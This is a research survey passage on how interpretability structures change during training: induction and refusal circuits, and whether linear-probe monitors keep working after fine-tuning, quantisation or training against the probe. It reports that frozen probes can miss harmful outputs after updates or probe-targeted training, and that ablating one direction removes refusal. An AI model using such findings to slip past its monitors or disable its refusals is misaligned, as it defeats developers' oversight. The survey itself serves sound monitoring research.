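The induction circuit described earlier, which continues repeated sequences, has the best-documented history. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that induction heads appeared within a short period early in training. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the loss curve had a visible bump.

The induction circuit forms in stages because an induction head needs another head to record the preceding tokens first. Hoogland and colleagues later saw this order in a two-layer model with three million weights, where previous-token heads formed before induction heads.

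Tigges and colleagues measured when induction heads and several other types of attention head formed in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name in the IOI task, followed after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Larger models did not consistently learn faster. The models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights learned the IOI task about as quickly as the 160-million-weight model, and more slowly than the sizes in between. All the Pythia models were trained on the same data, and Tigges and colleagues suggest that how often a pattern occurs in the data may determine when a model learns it.

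In 2026, Xu extended the dating of induction heads to three models that each use about one billion weights per token. The test texts were random tokens in which one pair began to repeat. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the correct earlier token was at least 50 times its attention to other positions. Xu also dated **attention sinks**, which are heads that contribute little because they direct most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text.

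| Model | Total training | At least three induction heads by | At least half of all heads are sinks by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 billion tokens | 6 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 3.0 trillion | 23 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5.1 trillion | 20 billion | 419 billion |

These dates are upper limits because the circuits could have formed at any time after Xu's previous checkpoint, which was at 1.1 billion tokens for Pythia and 10 billion for OLMo. OLMoE has no public checkpoint before 20 billion tokens, so its circuit may have formed as early as Pythia's. In the OLMo models, sinks became dominant 10 to 20 times later than induction heads formed, a gap much larger than this uncertainty. In OLMo 1B, the share of sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens. Attention can therefore reorganize suddenly long after induction heads form, which is the best-known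 case of such a change.

### A circuit that takes longer to assemble

Induction heads copy exact repetitions. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied a more demanding skill that builds on them. Their prompts list sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and end with a new sentence for the model to label.

Gao and Gao found the same division of labour in three fully trained models with three to four billion weights. Middle-layer heads store the class of each sentence at the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, other heads, called readers, attend to stored classes that match the new sentence and copy the labels found there. A signal from earlier layers indicates whether any label has occurred twice. Without this signal, the readers attend to the first token and the model tends to give no label.

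Gao and Gao then tested six pretraining checkpoints of the one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model and five of the seven-billion-weight one, looking for three abilities:

| Ability | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a label that has already repeated | From the first checkpoint (21 billion tokens) | From the first checkpoint (42 billion) |
| Withholding a label when none has repeated | Between 315 and 839 billion | By 42 billion |
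| Choosing a label by the class of the sentence | Never | By 630 billion |

They conclude that the circuit assembles in this order, but neither model shows the whole sequence. The smaller one shows only that withholding comes after copying, and the larger one only that choosing by class comes after withholding. Each result also rests on just thirty prompts, and the larger model was right on 67% of them after 630 billion tokens of training. The order is still plausible, because the model has nothing to withhold until it can copy, and readers cannot match classes until a head has stored them.

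In the same paper, Gao and Gao tested why the withholding signal forms by training small models with 3.4 million weights from scratch on an artificial version of the task. When the labels in the prompt always gave the right answer, the models learned to store and read classes but did not develop the signal. The researchers then changed the training data so that the examples were useful only if a label had repeated. Four of five models learned this version, and all four developed the signal. The training data determined whether this part of the circuit formed, at least in small models.

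### Heads that change jobs

After a circuit forms, the model can replace the heads in it and keep the same behaviour. Tigges and colleagues observed this in the 160-million-weight Pythia model. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, which raises the probability of the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, lost this role towards the end of training, while a head in the last layer took on more of it. The model's performance on the tasks that use these heads stayed about the same.

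To test whether the method of solving the task had changed too, Tigges and colleagues split the IOI circuit into three steps. First, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others then direct attention away from that name, and the last group copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. For each step, the researchers measured how much of the relevant effect on the answer passed through heads of the expected type, even if different heads were of that type at different times. These shares were generally above 50% and stayed stable after the circuit had formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. The models still used the three steps after some of the heads that carried them out had stopped doing so. However, IOI is a simple task, and the researchers warn that harder ones may allow more ways to reach the answer.

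Xu found that the induction circuits of the three larger models changed heads after they formed. The Jaccard index between the circuit at formation and the final circuit was only 0.29 to 0.33. In OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads at formation had lost nearly all their induction behaviour by the end of training. The OLMo 1B circuit kept all its heads and gained some. These circuits contain only three to six heads at the end of training, so a few changes lower the overlap a lot.

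Heads that lost the attention pattern did not always leave the circuit. In Pythia 1B, three declining heads turned into attention sinks. Ablating them lowered accuracy on the induction test by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit formed, but made no difference at the end of training. One declining head in OLMoE instead began to attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, which is also useful for induction. Ablating it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large loss because the intact model scored only about 4 to 5% on this artificial test by then. A search for only the typical induction pattern would have missed that head. Xu had only one training run of each model, so other runs may differ in which heads change and how.

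### A drop in the last 1% of training

The largest change in a circuit's importance came at the end of pretraining. Li and Subramani examined ten checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, eight from its main pretraining run of about 4 trillion tokens and two from separate anneals of about 51 billion tokens each. The necessity of the IOI circuit was between 50% and 70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main run, then fell to between 9% and 13% after the anneals.

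A circuit can still work when its necessity score is low. The score compares the circuit with random components, so it falls if the circuit matters less or if the random components matter more. The reuse figures support the first explanation. During most of the main run, 19% to 26% of the components important for a single IOI prompt belonged to a core that recurred in at least 95% of prompts, but in the anneals the share fell to 7%. The model apparently came to rely on different components for different prompts.

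The second explanation may also play a part, because the model has only 272 heads and MLP blocks, and the IOI circuit in this test could include up to 30% of them. Removing that many components at random after the anneals lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice task from 93–98% to 38–63%. IOI was also the only task with a clear result, since the model performed near chance on most of the others until the anneals. The drop on IOI is a good reason to retest a circuit after an anneal, but it doesn't show that anneals generally break up circuits.

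### Monitors tied to named components

Suppose a developer had used head 6 in layer 4 of the small Pythia model to monitor whether the model was copying names. The monitor would have worked from about 4 billion to 30 billion training tokens. After that, it would have indicated that the copying had stopped, although the model was still doing it. Such an error is especially serious when the behaviour is dangerous, because it would falsely reassure the developer.

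A monitor tied to a single head may fail even without further training. In the labelling circuit that Gao and Gao studied, no single reader head was necessary. In Qwen3 4B, removing one reader head lowered the preference for the right label by at most 0.09 nats, while removing 20 together lowered it by 0.74. The same was true of the heads that suppress the most recent label. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing any one of them changed the preference by at most 0.12 nats, while removing 24 together changed it by 1.90.

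Large groups of heads may last better. Gao and Gao took 189 heads they had identified in the base version of Qwen3 4B and tested the same heads in the chat version, without searching again. At the end of the prompt, they replaced the output of all the other heads with output from another prompt of the same kind. The 189 heads still preserved 79% of the effect that the labelled examples had on the answer, while a random group of the same size preserved almost none. Chat training had made the effect about 2.5 times as strong, but largely the same heads still produced it. This result covers only one model and one skill, and refusal circuits, which post-training changes more directly, may behave differently.

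A developer who wants to monitor a circuit during training therefore has to find it again at regular intervals, especially after the training data or the learning rate changes. Measuring a step of the computation, as Tigges and colleagues did, is safer than tracking a fixed list of attention heads. But it takes more work, because the developer has to identify which heads carry out the step at each checkpoint.

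### Looking for stages without a target

All these methods start from a task that the researchers chose, so they can't help find a structure that nobody expects. Two methods from singular learning theory, a statistical theory, instead measure how the loss responds when the weights change slightly.

The first is the **local learning coefficient** (LLC). Around a checkpoint, there is a region of weight settings with loss at most ε higher than the checkpoint's own. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the LLC. For a model with two weights whose loss rises as w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the second weight has no effect and the loss rises as w₁², the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. A lower LLC means the weights can change in more ways without harming the model, which researchers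 interpret as a simpler solution.

Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a model with millions of weights, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling weights w near the checkpoint's weights w\*:

λ̂ = nβ × (average of L(w) over the samples − L(w\*))

Here L is the loss on n examples, and β controls how far the samples can move into regions of higher loss. A common choice is β = 1/log n. An extra penalty keeps the samples close to w\*. The estimate is high if small changes to the weights tend to raise the loss a lot.

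Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC through the training of the three-million-weight model mentioned above. They divided training into five stages, LM1 to LM5, placing a boundary wherever the curve levelled off. Separate tests showed that the model learned which token tends to follow which in LM1 and longer common phrases in LM2. Previous-token heads formed in LM3 and induction heads in LM4. The tests did not link LM5 to a comparable new structure.

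The LLC is a single number for the whole model, so it can indicate that something has changed but not what. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied the same model with a more detailed measure called **susceptibility**. It relates one component C, here an attention head, to one token y that follows a context x:

susceptibility = −Cov(rise in the overall loss when only C's weights change, loss on y after x − overall loss)

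Cov is the covariance over weights sampled near the checkpoint. A negative susceptibility means changes to the head that harm the model overall also tend to make y less likely, which suggests the head normally helps predict y. A positive susceptibility suggests the head normally makes y less likely.

The model has 16 attention heads, so each token in its context gets a list of 16 susceptibilities. Wang and colleagues drew these lists as points on a two-dimensional map, using a program called UMAP that places similar lists close together. Biologists use the same program to map cells by gene activity. The researchers coloured the points by type of token, such as the start of a word, a number or part of a repeated sequence, and made a map for four checkpoints:

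| Checkpoint | Step | What the map shows |
|---|---|---|
| End of LM1 | 900 | A thin, elongated shape with little separation between types of token |
| End of LM3 | 9,000 | Starts and ends of words have moved apart, and some spacing tokens have left the main body |
| End of LM4 | 17,500 | The induction circuit has formed, and the body has thickened as repeated sequences separate from other tokens |
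| End of LM5 | 49,900 | Bands of different token types, with a separate "spacing fin" |

The thickening confirmed something researchers already knew about this model. The fin, which consists of spaces, line breaks and similar tokens, was a new finding, and it led Wang and colleagues to a structure in the model that counts spacing tokens. The maps of three other models, trained from different random starting weights and on data in a different order, looked much the same.

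The fin shows that the method can reveal an unexpected structure, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had already defined spacing as one of eight token types, each with its own colour, so the fin stood out. A structure that cut across the eight types would have been harder to notice. Wang and colleagues also point out that their model's small vocabulary turns many spaces into separate tokens, which partly explains why spacing is so important in this model. UMAP can distort large distances, although they checked that it did not create the main patterns.

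A more serious objection for safety is that researchers identified these stages after training had ended. A curve that levels off may be at a stage boundary or may only be pausing, and researchers need later checkpoints to tell which. Wang and colleagues also chose their four checkpoints using boundaries they already knew. Dating a stage afterwards is still useful, for example to work out which training data mattered at which stage, but it gives developers no warning.

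One reply is that a developer could calculate both measures during training, because the LLC and the susceptibilities at a checkpoint depend only on its weights and a sample of text. The similar maps from four runs also suggest that stages found in one run could help predict those in the next, if the architecture and data are the same. To test this, researchers would have to set a rule for detecting stages before a new run starts, apply it as the checkpoints arrive, and count the missed stages and false alarms.

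Xu offers some evidence that a head's internals can change before its behaviour does. Xu measured how many directions a head's output effectively uses across many test texts. For the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, this number rose from about 3 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens. At 1.1 billion tokens, the head still showed almost no induction behaviour, and it first passed the threshold at the 6-billion-token checkpoint. In every other head Xu examined that was an induction head at the end of training, the number also rose before or together with the induction behaviour.

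But Xu selected these heads because they ended up in the final circuit. Among all heads, those with the highest values included many attention sinks and general-purpose heads, so a developer watching this number during training would have known that a head was specializing but not what for.

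## Does a probe built at one checkpoint still work at a later one?

A probe is the easiest internal monitor to build, because it needs only labelled examples and the activations of one layer. A developer who keeps using it as training continues relies on later checkpoints representing the property it detects in the same way. A small example shows the difference between the two ways this can go wrong.

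Suppose activations have only two coordinates. Harmful inputs average (2, 0), benign inputs average (0, 0), and every input lies within 0.4 of its class average. The probe reads the first coordinate and flags anything above 1, so it makes no mistakes. If training then rotates the harmful average by 35 degrees, to about (1.64, 1.15), the gap between the class averages along the first coordinate shrinks from 2 to 1.64, but the probe still makes no mistakes.

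Suppose instead that nothing rotates and both classes shift by −1.5 along the first coordinate. The gap between them is still 2, and every harmful input still scores higher than every benign one. But the harmful inputs now average 0.5, and the probe misses all of them. A shift of +1.5 would make the probe flag every benign input.

**Ranking** is whether harmful inputs score higher than benign ones, which AUROC measures without using a threshold. **Calibration** here means whether the threshold still gives the error rates for which the developer chose it. In the example, the ranking stays perfect after both the rotation and the shift. The rotation only narrows the gap between harmful and benign scores, so the probe still works, but the shift makes the monitor useless. The angle between the old and new directions would be misleading in both cases, since it is 35 degrees when the probe works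 and zero when it fails.

### How well the ranking lasts

Rotations of this size do occur. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The training prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark that uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of its base model and to a distilled version, which had been fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

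The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes ranked prompts about as well as before. Their AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the successors. On a second benchmark, OR-Bench, it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. Distillation rotated directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness.

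The rotation also reduced the old probe's performance less than simple geometry predicts. If a class separation of d standard deviations gives an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the normal distribution function, we can calculate d from the AUROC. If both classes scatter equally in all directions, then after a rotation by θ the old probe should keep a fraction cos θ of the separation that a newly trained probe would find. For the distilled models, the predicted fraction was 0.82 to 0.86, but the measured fraction was 0.88 to 0.98. Part of the rotation may lie in directions that the probe gives no weight, where it cannot affect the score.

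*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found much larger losses. Duan froze probes for four properties at six layers of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then either fine-tuned the models or quantised them, which stores the weights with fewer bits. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and about one probe in seven ended below 0.70. Quantisation caused such a drop in only about 2% of cases.

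How often AUROC dropped this much depended heavily on what the probe detected. Over all the updates, it happened in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for a probe related to refusal. Duan trained this last, most stable probe on XSTest, which Tsatsos also used, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The choice of layer may explain more of the difference, because Tsatsos used the layer where each probe worked best, while Duan counted all six layers.

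Most of the signal that the frozen probes lost was still in the activations. Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases, and these probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

There is less evidence about pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. A probe trained at step 400,000 still had an AUROC of 0.74 at the final checkpoint, more than two million steps later. Another type of probe fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints, so how long a probe keeps working also depends on its design. Neither result applies to the first thousand or so steps, after which features turn almost perpendicular to their early directions.

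### When the threshold goes out of date

A stable AUROC does not show that a probe's threshold still works. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds so that probes for harmful prompts flagged 1% of benign ones. They then froze the probes and thresholds and ran the same prompts through updated models. They tested 16 public updates, two of them also on a second dataset, for 18 cases in total. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and every probe would have met Duan's criteria. Yet the false positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one.

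| Update | False positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning to preference training | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| OLMo 2 7B, preference training to final model | 1.06 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
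| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The first and last rows are real cases of the upward and downward shifts in the example. In the first, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is an average over many random splits of the prompts, so it differs a little from the ratio of these two averages.) In the last, the probe began to miss most harmful prompts, although it still ranked them almost as well as before.

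If the threshold stays fixed, a modest shift in benign scores can raise a probe's false-positive rate several-fold. If benign scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Moving the mean up by 1.3 standard deviations raises the rate to about 15%. If the mean stays the same but the standard deviation grows by half, the rate rises to about 6%.

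Shire and Kim tested whether changes in the mean and spread of the benign scores explain the change in the false positive rate. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, rescaling the old benign scores to the new mean and spread reproduced the change in the rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases. Shifting only the mean did so in 73%. In the 22 cases where the rate clearly changed, the figures were 77% and 41%, so the spread matters too.

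The OLMo rows suggest that supervised fine-tuning disrupts a probe's threshold more than the later stages do. Part of that jump may come from the input format, because the base model read plain text and the fine-tuned model read the same prompts in a chat template. When the researchers chose the layer again and read only the last position of the prompt, the jump stayed below a factor of two. However, Shire and Kim describe an anonymous study that applied frozen probes throughout the post-training of Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B and also found that most of the degradation came after supervised fine-tuning.

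Thresholds can go out of date quickly. In a separate experiment, Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model on different kinds of data. After 25 steps on safety data, the false positive rate at the worst layer was about 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. After 100 steps on safety data, the worst layer's rate was lower, at about 10 times the target. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a developer who checks a monitor only at the end of each stage could miss such a change.

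A developer can correct the threshold without new labels by running the same benign prompts through each new checkpoint and moving the threshold to where it again flags 1% of them. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim tried this, the false positive rate returned to within about 2% of its target. But this restores only the false positive rate. The Mistral probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after it with the new threshold. Measuring that loss requires labelled harmful prompts as well.

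Duan proposed a different repair, which uses unlabelled text to learn a map from the new activations back to the old ones. It fixed all 111 failed probes Duan tried it on, but by a lenient standard, since a probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUROC or reached 0.70. Shire and Kim tried two such maps on their nine cases. The probes still ranked examples well, but their false positive rates were still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cases with one map and in six with the other.

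New prompts can make a probe's threshold unreliable as much as a new checkpoint can. On the base models used to train the probes, Tsatsos found that a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sound harmful. On the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68% of these harmful-sounding prompts. The stored benign prompts therefore need to include some that sound harmful if the monitor will receive such prompts in use.

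### Frozen or refitted

Researchers who follow a property through training can keep one probe or fit a new one at every checkpoint. A frozen probe uses the same direction throughout, so if its AUROC falls, something in the model has changed. The concept's direction may have rotated, or the information may have become harder to read. A refitted probe adjusts to rotation, so it is better evidence that the information is still there. But its score can stay constant while the direction changes completely, and it may come to rely on a different cue that happens to separate the same examples. The same choice arises when monitoring a model's personality traits during training.

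Comparing a frozen probe with one refitted at each checkpoint is more informative than using either alone. If only the frozen probe gets worse, the property is still readable but the old probe no longer fits. If both get worse, a linear probe can no longer read the property as well from that layer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A probe frozen on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while one refitted at each checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. According to the paper, the gap between the two probes does not cleanly separate rotation from lost information.

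Reinforcement learning does not always change activations this much. Tsatsos also examined versions of the base models trained only by reinforcement learning, but excluded them because their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the originals. If a probe still works after such a small change, that is little evidence that it would work after a larger one.

Refitting a probe also takes more work than reusing it. Labels for a fixed set of texts stay valid across checkpoints. But if the probe is meant to detect something about the model's own answers, such as whether they are honest, each checkpoint generates new answers that somebody has to label.

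### Changes that accuracy does not show

Even a refitted probe reveals little once its accuracy is close to the maximum. In the early training of OLMo 2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson's probe for morally loaded words reached about 95% accuracy by step 4,000 and stayed there until the last checkpoint studied, at step 36,000. To detect further changes, Reblitz-Richardson introduced a measure called **fragility**. It involves adding random noise to the activations h and finding the level at which the probe stops working:

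σ\* = the smallest σ at which accuracy on h + noise falls below 60%

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A low σ\* means the classes are only narrowly separated or few directions carry the distinction, so the probe is fragile.

Averaged over the layers, σ\* fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, while accuracy stayed level. Most of this drop came from the size of the activations rather than from a more fragile representation. If all activations shrink to a quarter of their size, the same noise is four times as large relative to them, even though the classes are as distinct as before. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer to a standard size at every checkpoint, σ\* rose only from 13.8 to 15.0. Reblitz-Richardson considers comparisons within a single layer safe from this problem, but the small change after rescaling suggests that activation size also changes between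 checkpoints. These changes also affect frozen probes, because they alter the spread of the scores around a fixed threshold.

One result held after the correction. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of an early checkpoint on folk tales with a moral, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on text unrelated to morality. Probe accuracy was almost the same in all three, at 74% to 75%. The probe was more fragile on the copy trained on repeated statements, with a corrected σ\* of 1.37, against 1.75 for the tales and 1.87 for the unrelated text. The evidence is thin, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference between statements and tales is 0.01 to 0.91. A fragile probe might also be the first to fail when the model changes, but Reblitz-Richardson did not test this.

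### Training against a probe

None of these studies used the probe in training the model. If training instead rewards the model for a low probe score, a frozen probe stops measuring what it was built to detect. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a frozen probe for harmful content soon gave low scores, although the model continued to comply with harmful requests. The training objective itself had produced the downward shift described in the example. It moved the activations for harmful and benign answers in the same direction, which put the harmful ones on the benign side of the probe's boundary, but the two classes were still separable.

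The researchers got a better result when they refitted the probes continuously. Harmful compliance fell, and a model's score on a test of honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. During training, the refitted probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees from their original directions. Some of that rotation may come from the fitting, because many different directions can separate the same examples in a space with thousands of dimensions.

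People disagree about whether developers should train on such signals at all. The paper cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that they never should because a model may learn to evade the tools its developers need to check it. The researchers offer their results as evidence against such a strict rule. After training against refitted probes, they could still detect harmful content with completely new linear probes at an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, and dishonesty at 0.98 to 0.99, close to the values before training.

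These results come from at most 50 training steps on models with up to 14 billion weights, and longer or stronger training might hide more. On the prompts that pressured the model to lie, a new probe reached only 0.73 even before training, and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. Training also did not always change behaviour as intended. The models trained against harmfulness probes rarely refused outright, and often treated a harmful request as harmless or wrote broken text. A developer who uses a probe in training therefore needs to check the model's behaviour separately, and to fit a new probe on fresh labels before relying on one as a monitor.

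## What happens to refusal during safety training and later fine-tuning?

Researchers have studied the internals of refusal more than those of any other safety-relevant behaviour. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that adding or ablating a single direction can switch refusal on or off in chat models. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) summarises later work that found several directions that affect refusal. Later work has also shown that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal.

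Refusal still depends heavily on the main direction. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) ablated this direction in four chat models, and refusal collapsed even though the other directions remained.

### From the base model to the finished assistant

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* follows this direction through five released checkpoints of the one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model: the base model, the models after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and a round of reinforcement learning, and the final assistant. At each checkpoint, the author ran 60 harmful prompts, estimated the direction as a difference of means, and measured

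effect of the direction = refusal rate of the intact model − refusal rate with the direction ablated

The base model rarely refused, and the direction had a negligible effect. The other four checkpoints refused nearly all the prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, the direction was close to the final one and about the same length, but had a much smaller effect. Rotation or lengthening therefore does not explain why its effect later grew. Later layers may have come to depend on it more, or the model may have lost other routes to refusal.

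The author warns that this comparison does not isolate what any one stage contributed, because the checkpoints also differ in their data and training length. The effect could have grown because of preference training itself or because of the examples used in that stage.

Nguyen and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the training method. They took three base models of eight or nine billion weights and trained separate copies of each to refuse, using supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on written-out safety reasoning, or a form of preference training. For all three models, the copies' refusal directions moved away from the base model's direction and from one another, and the copy trained on reasoning differed most from the other two. The data were not fully matched, since the preference copies were trained on about 11,000 prompts and the others on 20,000.

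The two results are consistent if each training stage keeps the refusal direction from the previous stage. The later OLMo stages started from a model that already had a working refusal direction and kept it, while copies that learned refusal separately arrived at different directions.

Checkpoints with similar refusal rates can also respond differently to further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six versions of a model that differ in the last part of their pretraining. After the same supervised fine-tuning, their refusal rates were within a few percentage points of each other. After the same preference training, the version labelled "safety" refused significantly more often than four of the other five. The ratio of variation between versions to variation within them rose from 3.3 after fine-tuning to 16.4 after preference training.

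### Is there refusal in the base model?

The negligible effect in the OLMo base model is weak evidence that the model has no refusal direction. The effect cannot exceed the intact model's refusal rate, so it has to be small in a model that hardly refuses. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* also notes that the base model may have refusal mechanisms that this estimate misses. A more informative test would be to add the direction from a later checkpoint to the base model and see whether the model starts refusing.

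Arditi and colleagues looked for the chat models' refusal direction in the corresponding base models. The base models' activations had a high cosine similarity with this direction on harmful prompts and a low one on harmless prompts, much as in the chat models. They concluded that safety training repurposes an existing representation. Their measurement shows that base models separate harmful from harmless requests along this direction, but not that the direction makes them refuse. The direction may represent harmfulness in the base model and become linked to refusal only during safety training.

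Some base models do refuse, however. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, searched three models for a refusal circuit, a small set of MLP neurons that can produce refusals when the other MLP neurons are switched off. The circuits they found made up less than 1% of each model, and on their own they refused every harmful prompt in a second dataset. The researchers then measured how often the full models refused with the circuit ablated, and with an equal number of random neurons ablated instead:

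| Model | Intact | Refusal circuit ablated | Random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 55% | 0% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 61% | 1% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 36% | 1% | 42% |

Only the first two rows concern base models. In Qwen, removing random neurons also eliminated more than half of the refusals, so refusal in that model is sensitive to any kind of damage. The search may also have created some of the ability it found, because it selected neurons based on whether they produced refusals. Yu and colleagues tested the isolated circuits only on harmful prompts, so the circuits might refuse harmless ones too.

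A training experiment gives better evidence that these neurons matter. The researchers restricted safety fine-tuning either to the circuit they had already found or to the same number of random neurons. Averaged over four runs, the Llama model gave harmful answers to 5% of test prompts after training on the circuit and 20% after training on random neurons. For Qwen, the figures were 11% and 20%. Training the neurons that already supported refusal thus strengthened it more than training random ones.

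Base models therefore seem to have at least part of what they need to refuse. They distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and some already decline many harmful requests, though how much they refuse varies between models. It is still unclear whether the small OLMo base model has a hidden refusal mechanism.

### Why refusal depends so much on one direction

Repetitive training data may explain the concentration. Refusals in safety datasets often begin with the same words, and *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* derives what this does to the activations. Let wₜ be the readout's vector for token t and pₜ the probability that the model gives to that token. If the training answer begins with token r, the gradient of the loss on that first token, with respect to the final activation, is

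gradient = (sum over t of pₜ × wₜ) − wᵣ

Training moves the activation against the gradient, and so towards wᵣ. If every refusal begins with "I'm sorry", training pushes the activations for all harmful prompts in nearly the same direction.

**Stable rank** measures how many directions a set of vectors effectively uses. For the first tokens of the training refusals, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals begin with the same token and 4 if they are split evenly among four first tokens.

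To test the explanation, the author took small training steps on the finished OLMo assistant and recorded how its activations moved. Training on refusals moved them one way along the refusal direction, while training on compliant answers or random English words moved them the other way. The movement matched the refusal direction only partly. In a middle layer, the main axis of movement had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring sign.

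The author then trained copies of the assistant to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with between 1 and 16 different first tokens. For a fair comparison, the author examined each copy at the first checkpoint where it refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained on more varied refusals had activations with a higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction reduced their refusals less.

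This supports the idea that the wording of the training data affects how concentrated refusal becomes. But the evidence comes from one small model and few prompts. The derivation also covers only supervised fine-tuning and the first token of each answer, so it does not explain why the direction's effect grew in the later OLMo stages.

### Several directions in one model

Coalson and Hong made refusal less concentrated by fine-tuning chat models in ten rounds. In each round, they identified a direction that mediated refusal in the current model, then trained the model to refuse while that direction and all earlier ones were ablated. The model therefore had to learn a new way to refuse each time.

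They then tested whether the directions from different rounds still worked in the final checkpoint. They added each direction on its own while the model answered harmless requests, and counted how many directions made it comply less often. They also counted the directions that were significantly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones:

| Model | Directions that cut compliance below 80% | Directions that cut it below 10% | Directions more active on harmful prompts |
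|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4 | 2 | 7 |

Several directions thus remained causally active after further rounds of training. They were also redundant in the Llama model, where ablating all ten raised the share of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. The model must therefore also have had refusal mechanisms outside these ten directions.

Coalson and Hong trained a comparison model with only the latest direction ablated in each round. Five of its directions also cut compliance below 80% when added, but ablating all of them together raised the share of harmful answers to 97%. Both tests are necessary because a direction that can cause refusal is not necessarily a backup for the others.

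The rounds in this experiment force a model to find new refusal directions, which ordinary safety training does not do. The ordinary chat models that Coalson and Hong tested depended on a single direction. Their result shows that refusal directions learned at different times can coexist, but not that they normally do.

### A stable direction and changing circuits

Yu and colleagues also followed the refusal circuit of Llama 3 8B through the first 20 or so checkpoints of supervised safety training. They started each search from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint and measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 at the start to 0.78, and the overlap between the base model and later checkpoints was about 0.60. They conclude that the circuit changes gradually during alignment.

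They also ran several independent searches on a single checkpoint. The resulting circuits could each produce refusals on their own, but their average overlap was only 0.26. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 41% of their neurons, far more than the roughly 1% expected by chance. The model evidently has many overlapping sets of neurons sufficient for refusal.

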